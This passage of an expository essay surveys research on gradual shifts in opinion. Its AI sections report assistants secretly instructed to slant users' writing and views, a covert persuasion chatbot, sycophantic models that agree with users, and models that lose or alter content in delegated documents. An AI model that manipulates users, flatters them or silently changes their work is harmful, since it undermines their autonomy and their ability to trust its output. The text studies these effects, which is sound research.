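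Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried the method on opinions that people might be expected to know better. Participants recruited at Lund University marked on a line how far they agreed with twelve statements about Swedish politics, for example that the state should take schools back from local councils. The tablet secretly moved two answers to the other side of the midpoint. The experimenter then went through four answers with each person, including the two altered ones. Half the participants only read out their position, and the others also had to explain it. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

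| | First experiment (140 people) | Second experiment (232 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected both swaps | 28% | 30% |
| Corrected one | 40% | 41% |
| Corrected neither | 32% | 29% |
| Accepted swaps: new answer on the opposite side from the original, same session | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted swaps: the same, one week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: the same, one week later | 12% | 17% |

About seven in ten people caught at least one swap. When people missed a swap, their opinions changed substantially, and part of the change remained a week later, when Strandberg and colleagues last measured it.

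These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because people accepted swaps mainly on questions where they had been less sure of their answer. As with the Palo Alto housewives, a fair comparison includes everyone, so it must count the swaps people caught as well as those they missed. Across all swaps, answers moved about 13 millimetres further than unaltered ones on a 100-millimetre line in the first experiment, and 12 in the second. A week later the differences were about 5 and 7 millimetres.

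The same caution applies to the paper's most striking claim, that explaining a false answer entrenches it. Among accepted swaps, having to give reasons added about 10 millimetres to the shift in the same session. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more swaps, 53 percent against 44 in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second, so those who still accepted one may have had the weakest views to begin with. Across all swaps, giving reasons added only about 3 millimetres in each experiment, which could be chance. Longer explanations of accepted answers didn't go with larger shifts either. Asking the baker to justify a step might attach her to it, but it could also help her notice that it isn't what she wanted. These experiments can't establish which effect is stronger.

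People who tended to think carefully, as measured by three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, corrected more of the swaps, while people who were more involved in politics did not. Among those who accepted a false answer, puzzle scores made no detectable difference to how far their opinions moved.

Strandberg and colleagues do not regard the shifts as irrational. A person who faintly remembers giving one answer but sees a record of another has some reason to settle between them, and on average people moved about half the distance of the swap. They seem to have inferred their views partly from what they believed they had said. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* extended the method to studies around real elections and also examined effects on voting intentions.

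The baker's record of her decisions was true, so nobody deceived her in this way. She could still have read the list of vans and cafés as evidence that she had always wanted to grow, and that would have changed the standard she judged by. The experiments don't test this, because they need a false record to separate the effect of the record from the opinion behind it. They are more relevant to an assistant that summarizes earlier conversations wrongly. If the assistant wrote that she had wanted to expand from the start, she might not correct it, and her memory of what she first wanted would then change along with her plans.

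### The order of moral cases

Philosophers should be the hardest people to sway in this way, since their work involves reasoning about consistency. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared them with other academics and with non-academics. Everyone rated versions of the *trolley problem*, a family of cases about killing one person to save five, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In the push case, someone saves the five by pushing a man in front of the boxcar.

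Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of the push case, some of them read a drop case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man. The table shows the percentage who rated the two cases they read as morally the same.

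| Group | Switch case first | Push or drop case first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, outside universities | 53 | 68 |
| 2012, other academics | 55 | 71 |
| 2012, all philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| 2012, 91 philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50 | 75 |
| 2015, 99 philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26 | 56 |
| 2015, 376 other philosophers | 42 | 52 |

Order affected specialists' judgements no less than other people's. The specialists' shift was larger in both studies, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2015 study, philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or said they had a stable opinion about them, showed order effects at least as large as the rest did.

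Half the participants in 2015 were also told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining other versions of the case, and they could not answer for at least 15 seconds. They typically took 98 seconds over the first case, twice as long as the other participants. The extra thought changed their verdicts, since 39 percent of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the other participants. But the order of the cases made as much difference as before, and the study was large enough to detect even a small reduction in this effect.

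Wording also affected how philosophers chose between two responses to a disaster. The riskier option was chosen by 79 percent when the choice was described in terms of how many people would die, and by 32 percent when the same outcomes were described in terms of how many would be saved. The instructions to reflect, which suggested thinking of other ways to describe the case, did not reduce this effect either.

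Participants reflected in the way that stepwise endorsement requires, and the previous case still influenced their judgement. However, they thought about an imaginary boxcar for only a minute and a half, much less time than the baker spent thinking about a loan.

However, the order effect was mostly the opposite of the one the baker would need to fear. Four is the neutral point on the scale, and higher numbers are worse. The switch case averaged 3.2 (mildly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it after a case about pushing or dropping a man. The push case moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 after the switch case. Approving the milder act did little to make people accept the harsher one, but condemning the harsher act made them considerably stricter about the milder one. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) likewise found in *Order effects in moral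 judgment* that order shifts only judgements of actions people normally find acceptable.

List's rule of priority to the past, under which early commitments constrain later ones, fits only half of this pattern. People carried their condemnation of pushing over to the switch, but those who had first approved the switch mostly still condemned pushing, treating the two cases as different. If people judge plans as they judged the boxcar cases, a baker who had considered the delivery firm first would have been warier of the second oven, but accepting the oven first would have done little to make her accept the firm.

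### Whether the principles moved too

A changed verdict on one case shows a changed standard only if it carries over to the next case. The first study came closest to testing this by asking, after all the cases, about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating the push and switch cases differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it if they had read the switch case first, and 46 percent if they had read the push case first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among ethics PhDs, they were 62 and 29 percent.

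The philosophers seem to have fitted their principle to verdicts that depended partly on the order of the cases. The gap grew from 16 points with one pair to 42 with two, a rare hint that such effects add up over several steps. The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect on the principle. In that study, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first, and 62 percent after reading the other case first. But only 66 of them were in conditions close to the original, too few to rule out a shift of the original size, and the study did not repeat the test with two pairs. The effect of order on verdicts is therefore much better established than its effect on principles.

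Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, doubts that even the verdicts reveal much about expertise. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her answer, so those whose answers changed with the order may never have formed a settled view. Rini also points out that in the first study only 42 percent of philosophers, and 34 percent of ethicists, changed their view of the doctrine with the order. The 2015 questions about stable opinions were partly a reply to Rini, though professionals may be reluctant to call their own views unstable. This criticism is less comforting for the baker than for philosophy, because she had never run a business before and can have had few settled views about vans and wholesale.

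Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised another possibility, that people learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. This is plausible for newcomers, but less so for specialists who have known both cases for years. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys*, defends the specialists by arguing that expertise with thought experiments requires considering scenarios in their proper context, which a questionnaire removes. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who discuss the dispute in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested for five biases and found that expert ethicists showed some of them but did slightly better than laypeople.

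The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that the order of cases may have influenced the whole field. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, he quoted his own 2008 discussion of a case in which the side track loops back, so that the one person's body stops the trolley. Moral philosophers widely think turning the trolley is permissible in this case, but they first met it alongside the ordinary switch case. When Otsuka taught his students the push case first and then a looping one, most of those who gave an opinion thought turning the trolley was wrong. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

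## Experiments with AI suggestions and AI conversation

In the experiments on choice and order, researchers decided what people considered and when. An AI writing assistant has a similar influence on someone writing an argument, because it suggests the next words while she is still working out what she thinks. Several teams have given such assistants a hidden slant and then measured the writers' own opinions. Others have studied longer contact, from eight rounds of advice to eight weeks of everyday use. Nearly all of this evidence is about the changed standard, meaning whether an AI system alters the views a person uses to judge what comes next.

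### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people). Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

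People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and accepted 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. The slant was strongest in posts written in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes.

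Their opinions changed as well. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Random assignment gave the two assistants similar groups of people, who then moved in opposite directions. The two groups can't both have moved closer to the truth, so some people now held an opinion because of which assistant they happened to get. Some of the shift could still be learning, since a suggestion may remind a writer of a benefit or a harm she had overlooked.

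Few people noticed the assistant's slant. When its suggestions matched the writer's view, 10 percent of writers said they were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions opposed it. Only about a fifth of the writers whose views the suggestions opposed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues also checked whether the assistant persuaded people gradually. If each suggestion had added to the effect of the last, the difference between the groups' sentences should have grown as the posts went on, but it was about as large in the first sentence as in the last. The assistant's influence in this experiment therefore didn't depend on a long chain of suggestions, though five sentences may be too few for gradual persuasion to show.

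The researchers waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before writing, because asking beforehand might have committed them to an answer. The groups' earlier opinions should have been the same on average, but their recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant they had used. This difference was about two thirds as large as the difference in their present opinions. If the baker's memory works like this, asking her after two years what she originally wanted would make her drift look smaller than it was.

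### When warnings fail and corrections work

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in a March 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. More than 2,500 people took part, and their views moved towards the assistant's slant across topics and political leanings. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

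That comparison suggests that the content of the arguments is only part of the cause. People who accept a suggestion put it into their own text, and writing in favour of a view seems to have an effect beyond that of reading about it. The students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees shifted about as much as the people with slanted assistants.

The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Both groups' attitudes still shifted, Naaman told Scientific American.

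A correction can work better than a warning. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking to a model that argued for the conspiracy. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

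The difference may be that a correction identifies which claims were false, whereas a warning about bias leaves people to work out which of their own thoughts to distrust. If so, corrections would do little to protect the baker, because her view that a van was worth buying rested on true statements about couriers and cafés. A view on the death penalty may likewise rest on true statements about courts and crime.

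### How a small bias grew

Researchers built the slant into the writing assistants. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed that a slant can also begin with people's own small errors, which an AI then amplifies and passes on to other people.

In the first stage, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

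Glickman and Sharot then used these 5,000 judgements to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network classified 65 percent of new sets as "more sad". When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias.

The bias grew because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose people answered by tossing a coin that came up "sad" 53 percent of the time. The best prediction would be "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this bias, and it answered "sad" every time. When they trained one on correct answers with only 3 percent switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

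In the last stage, 50 new people first judged sets of faces alone and then did 300 more alongside the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 49.9 percent at baseline to 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4 percent by the sixth.

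Three other groups of 50 went through the same last stage with a different source of answers or a false label on it.

| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | Their own first answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No clear change (51.5% on average) |

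The network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI both contributed to the growth in people's bias. Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not train a second network on the last group's answers, and that group's bias was still smaller than the network's. More rounds could plausibly increase people's bias further, but that is an extrapolation.

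An assistant that learns from approvals could enlarge a bias as the network did. Suppose the baker accepts suggestions to expand slightly more often than suggestions to stay small, but is otherwise unpredictable. An assistant that always made the suggestion she was most likely to accept would only suggest expanding. This would exaggerate her slight preference, even though she had approved every suggestion.

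The same learning can improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and again gave their own estimates first. Their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. When other people worked with just one of these two algorithms for five blocks, those with the biased one became more biased from block to block, and those with the accurate one became more accurate.

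People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the bad one had influenced them just as much. So they could not reliably tell how much a bad adviser had changed them. The researchers could tell whether people's judgments had improved or worsened because the dots task had a correct answer. There is no such check for the baker's choice between a shop and a delivery firm.

In a third experiment, the slant came from Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the results were white men. After seeing these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 percent of trials, up from 32 percent. The figure barely changed among people who saw abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of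 these effects last.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also change people's judgement by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In three experiments with 2,405 participants, they then tested how such agreement affects people.

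An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, such as a quarrel over household duties. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

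| Agreeing AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Wish to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

These percentages compare average ratings, mostly on seven-point scales. With the agreeing AI, people rated themselves about one point more certain that they were right in their own conflicts and about half a point less willing to make amends. The agreeing AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences.

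The comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement alone. The critical version had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the figures measure the difference between an AI that supports people and one that condemns what they did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the published experiments in similar terms. Without a neutral adviser for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from people growing more certain and how much from people having second thoughts. Some may also have preferred the agreeing version because the other one scolded them. However, the agreeing version was realistic, since it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

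*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different result for political conversations. An AI system tried to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. Agreement may therefore matter more in a personal quarrel, where someone wants to feel she behaved well, than on a question of policy.

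Even with these limits, the sycophancy results show why a person's approval of each reply is a poor signal. In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to the replies that took them further from what outsiders thought was right. An assistant trained on those ratings would learn to agree more. Asking users whether the advice was fair wouldn't solve the problem, because people described the agreeing and critical versions as objective about equally often.

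### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the researchers chose the topic or made sure that it came up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slanted assistant under conditions closer to everyday life. They built a general-purpose chatbot on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

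For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. When there was a natural opening, it argued against the person's existing view in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 had an ordinary version. The researchers had picked 632 of those 1,738 at random to have one more conversation during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income. About 510 of the 632 took the survey and had that conversation. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn instead.

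| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. People who used the covert version were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

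The overt conversation was highly persuasive even though people could tell what the chatbot was doing. Warnings also failed in the writing experiments. However, according to the title of a 2026 paper by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, cited by Velez and colleagues, a "light-touch AI literacy intervention" helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. Whether awareness helps may depend on what people learn and when.

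### What the result implies for gradual influence

This experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that small influences add up than it first appears, because participants encountered very few of them. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, four in ten never saw a mention. People in the group averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

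Dividing the total shift of 0.034 by 1.2 gives roughly 0.028 standard deviations per argument. If every argument had that effect and none of it wore off, about thirteen would match the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more arguments (1.87 on average, against 0.78 for those with the fewest) but were no more persuaded. At 0.028 each, though, the extra arguments would have added only 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably, so it doesn't show whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate.

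Fading matters too. If each argument adds $d$ and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, then the total after many arguments approaches

$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}.$$

If each argument has an effect of $d = 0.028$ and half of it survives until the next, the total never exceeds 0.056. If nine tenths survives, the total can reach 0.28, which is close to the effect of the open conversation. Frequent contact would then matter a great deal, because less of the effect would wear off between arguments.

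Some evidence suggests that the effects fade. In a pilot study, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid people to discuss the subject with it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of people who heard a balanced account. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. In the main experiment, people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey showed a shift of 0.099, but they were not a random group. Fading may also explain part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much would have lasted.

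### Suggestions about one's own project

An assistant helping with a bakery could have much more influence than this chatbot, for three reasons. The baker raises the subject herself every time, while basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. The assistant also makes its suggestions openly and at length, so they resemble the persuasive conversation more than the covert asides. And it suggests ways to reach goals she already has, whereas the chatbot argued against what people believed.

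Her steps also have more lasting effects. An opinion about basic income can drift back over nine weeks, but she still has the van and owes loan repayments every month. In the formula above, $r$ is close to 1 for anything she has bought or signed. Each purchase also gives her assistant a reason for its next proposal, whereas the chatbot's arguments about basic income did not build on one another.

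Other differences would reduce the assistant's influence. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views about it, while the baker knows her street and has her own savings at stake. Most of the systems in these experiments also pushed consistently in one direction. If an assistant's suggestions randomly favoured growing the bakery or keeping it small, they would largely cancel out. Twelve equal steps, each randomly forward or back, typically leave a person about $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ steps from the start, instead of 12. How far an ordinary assistant would take her depends on whether it has a consistent leaning, or acquires one by building on whatever she accepts.

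In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, which is a good reason not to base election forecasts on laboratory results. It is weaker evidence against gradual changes to a business plan over two years of private conversations, because nobody would have been looking for them.

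None of these experiments compares gradual with abrupt AI suggestions, so none directly tests whether a chain of small steps takes people where a single large proposal would not. Jakesch and colleagues' assistants were fully slanted from the first sentence, and Glickman and Sharot's network was as biased in the first block as in the last. The open and covert conversations about basic income differed in gradualness, but also in length, frequency and timing.

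To test this directly, researchers could first record what each person wants from a project of her own. They would then randomly assign some people to receive a complete plan as one proposal and others to receive the same plan in twelve steps. If far more people in the second group accepted the whole plan, the small steps would be responsible. The researchers could then show everyone what they had written at the start and ask whether they still wanted the plan. People who hadn't noticed how far the plan was from their original aims might now reject it. Those whose standards had changed would still keep it, and the researchers would have to find out whether they had learned something.

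## Tests of what repeated AI edits do to a document

Researchers can measure how far a document has changed by comparing later versions with the first. If the baker had saved her first business plan, for example, anyone could compare it with the twelfth. A person's earlier values aren't saved this way, and people who had just written with an AI assistant that favored one side remembered their earlier opinions differently depending on which side it favored.

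Several teams have made this kind of comparison with essays, online arguments, working documents and program code. Their results are mainly relevant to the unnoticed difference. But in most of these tests, no person approved the steps.

### How to measure the distance

One method uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two versions, a common measure of their similarity is

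$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Embeddings work on any text, but they mix meaning with style. A formal rewrite of a chatty letter may end up further from the original than a copy that has lost the word "not".

Content checks are stricter. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each with the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower it. Such a program misses anything its author did not think to list, such as the tone of the recipe's introduction.

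Laban and colleagues combined these checks with reversible tasks. They told a model to make a change and then, in a fresh session, to undo it. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is an error, and nobody has to write a correct answer in advance. But many of the revisions authors care about, such as sharpening a vague argument, can't be reversed because no instruction will bring back the exact original.

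### Revisions that move the same way

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each drafted an essay on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They compared the embeddings of the students' and the models' revisions.

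The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and in a common direction, into a region that no human essay occupied, even when the researchers asked for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

Some of the movement was a change of style. Under the minimal instruction, the models removed 31 to 56 percent of pronouns and used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. But some claims changed too. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". A student checking only for spelling mistakes could easily have accepted that sentence.

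The common direction matters because such changes would add up over a long chain instead of cancelling out. But Abdulhai and colleagues tested only one revision of each draft. A second revision might push the essay further the same way, or it might change little because the text already had the form the model tends to produce.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of those used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

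That combination suggests that people can approve of the final text while noticing that it no longer sounds like them. It doesn't show that the AI took away their opinions. The researchers assigned access to the AI at random, but participants decided how much to use it, and someone with no firm view on money may be more inclined to let a model write the essay.

### Eleven rounds of small edits

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) tested many rounds of editing in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to make abusive or muddled arguments from online debates more appropriate by proposing small edits that a writer could accept or reject one at a time. An edit passed their similarity check if the new sentence's embedding was close enough to that of the sentence it replaced. They set the threshold low enough that about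 99 percent of edits by human writers would pass.

They then kept feeding the model's output back into it until the share of arguments that an automatic classifier rated as appropriate stopped rising. This took 11 rounds with 225 arguments.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that passed the similarity check | 91.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Similarity of the whole argument to the original (1 = identical) | 0.742 | 0.568 | 0.499 |
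| Arguments rated appropriate | 42.2% | 61.3% | 66.2% |

After the second round, someone monitoring only the individual edits would have seen little change, but the arguments kept moving away from what their authors had written. When Ziegenbein and colleagues counted only edits that also passed checks for fluency and resemblance to human editing, the whole argument's similarity to the original still fell from 0.84 to 0.54.

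These edits to real text work like the numerical model of approved steps, because the check compares each sentence with its latest version and the reference point moves with the edits. The drift slowed, as it would for a Gandhi whose tolerance for further change kept shrinking. More than half of the total distance came in the first round, and the eleventh lowered the similarity by only 0.013. The texts also became easier for a language model to predict, which fits Ziegenbein and colleagues' view that they were moving towards a generic kind of appropriateness.

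Whether this was a loss depends on who is judging. Three paid raters compared four edited versions of each of 100 arguments, including those from rounds 1 and 11, and the round-11 version came first 82 percent of the time. But they were rating overall quality, and none of them had written the arguments. The people who did might have objected to losing a point that the raters never knew was gone. Some of the change was also intended, because removing an insult changes what a text says.

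*ConserveEdit* (2026) studied repeated edits to images. Drift stayed flat when the system tied every edit to the source image, but accumulated when the system used the current image as its reference and did not confine each edit to a marked area. The result shows how much can depend on the choice of reference, but not which reference a person should use, because a picture, unlike a person, has no values that change.

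A document's score can also rise with every round of edits while the document moves further from what its owner wants. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), language models repeatedly refined 183 clinical notes. An AI judge found 176 of them more complete afterwards, but 165 overlapped less with the reference notes in the dataset. The judge rewarded listing every fact from the consultation, whereas the reference notes were selective. A doctor might prefer either kind of note, but if she wanted a selective one, every reported improvement would have taken her further from it.

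### Errors that nobody would approve

Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, measures a different kind of change. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. The benchmark runs ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. It starts from real documents, usually a few thousand words long, and adds related files that the model doesn't need.

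The researchers tested 19 models, which lost an average of 50 percent of a document's content by the end. The three best lost an average of 25 percent. The table gives the content score for those three and for an older model. A large failure is a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
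| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Results varied a good deal by field and document length. Nearly all the models handled Python code without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached the researchers' standard of 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4's final score was 91 percent for documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 60 percent for documents ten times as long. Giving it tools for reading files and running code slightly lowered its final score.

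Newer models have since replaced all three leaders, so the 25 percent figure applies to early 2026. Models had improved quickly until then, with only 16 months between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4 in the table, and current models probably lose less. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft, which employs the researchers, described the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps and said commercial products can reduce such errors by verifying the work.

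These losses happen without the person's approval, so they are not drift through approved steps. Someone who asks for her accounts to be sorted by expense has approved the sorting but not the loss of a payment. If she saw the missing line, she would want it back, and so would her earlier and later selves. An essay that has become more neutral is a harder case, because its author might read the new version and decide it is fairer.

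The errors also built up differently. About 80 percent of the total loss came from large failures in a few round trips, with near-perfect work in between. Unlike the tiny steps of the self-torturer's dial, these failures were large enough that someone who compared the document before and after each task would notice most of the damage. In the 11-round test, most of the edits would have passed the same kind of comparison.

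### When the surrounding text changes to match

Even a direct comparison can fail if enough of the text has changed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) took 80 passages and altered the strength of one claim in each, for example by changing "some streams" to "all streams". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four AI judges then saw the original and altered passages side by side and had to say whether the meaning was the same, which it never was.

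| Judge | Approved when only the claim changed | Approved when the rest was reworded too | The same rewrites, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

(The totals differ because some judges' answers were unusable.)

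A judge could notice a change and still approve it. In one passage, where "often" had become "always", DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own but approved the full rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor" shift between the two words. Alice similarly dismissed small increases in pain. When a checklist told the judges to look at qualifications, frequency, certainty and similar features, DeepSeek rejected the same rewrite.

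Kaliutau examined 24 of the rewrites and found that 20 may have changed the meaning in some further way, so the rise in approvals can't be attributed only to camouflage around one sentence. The passages were also chosen to make the altered claim clear, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary editing. A checklist can also make a judge too strict. Given the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading.

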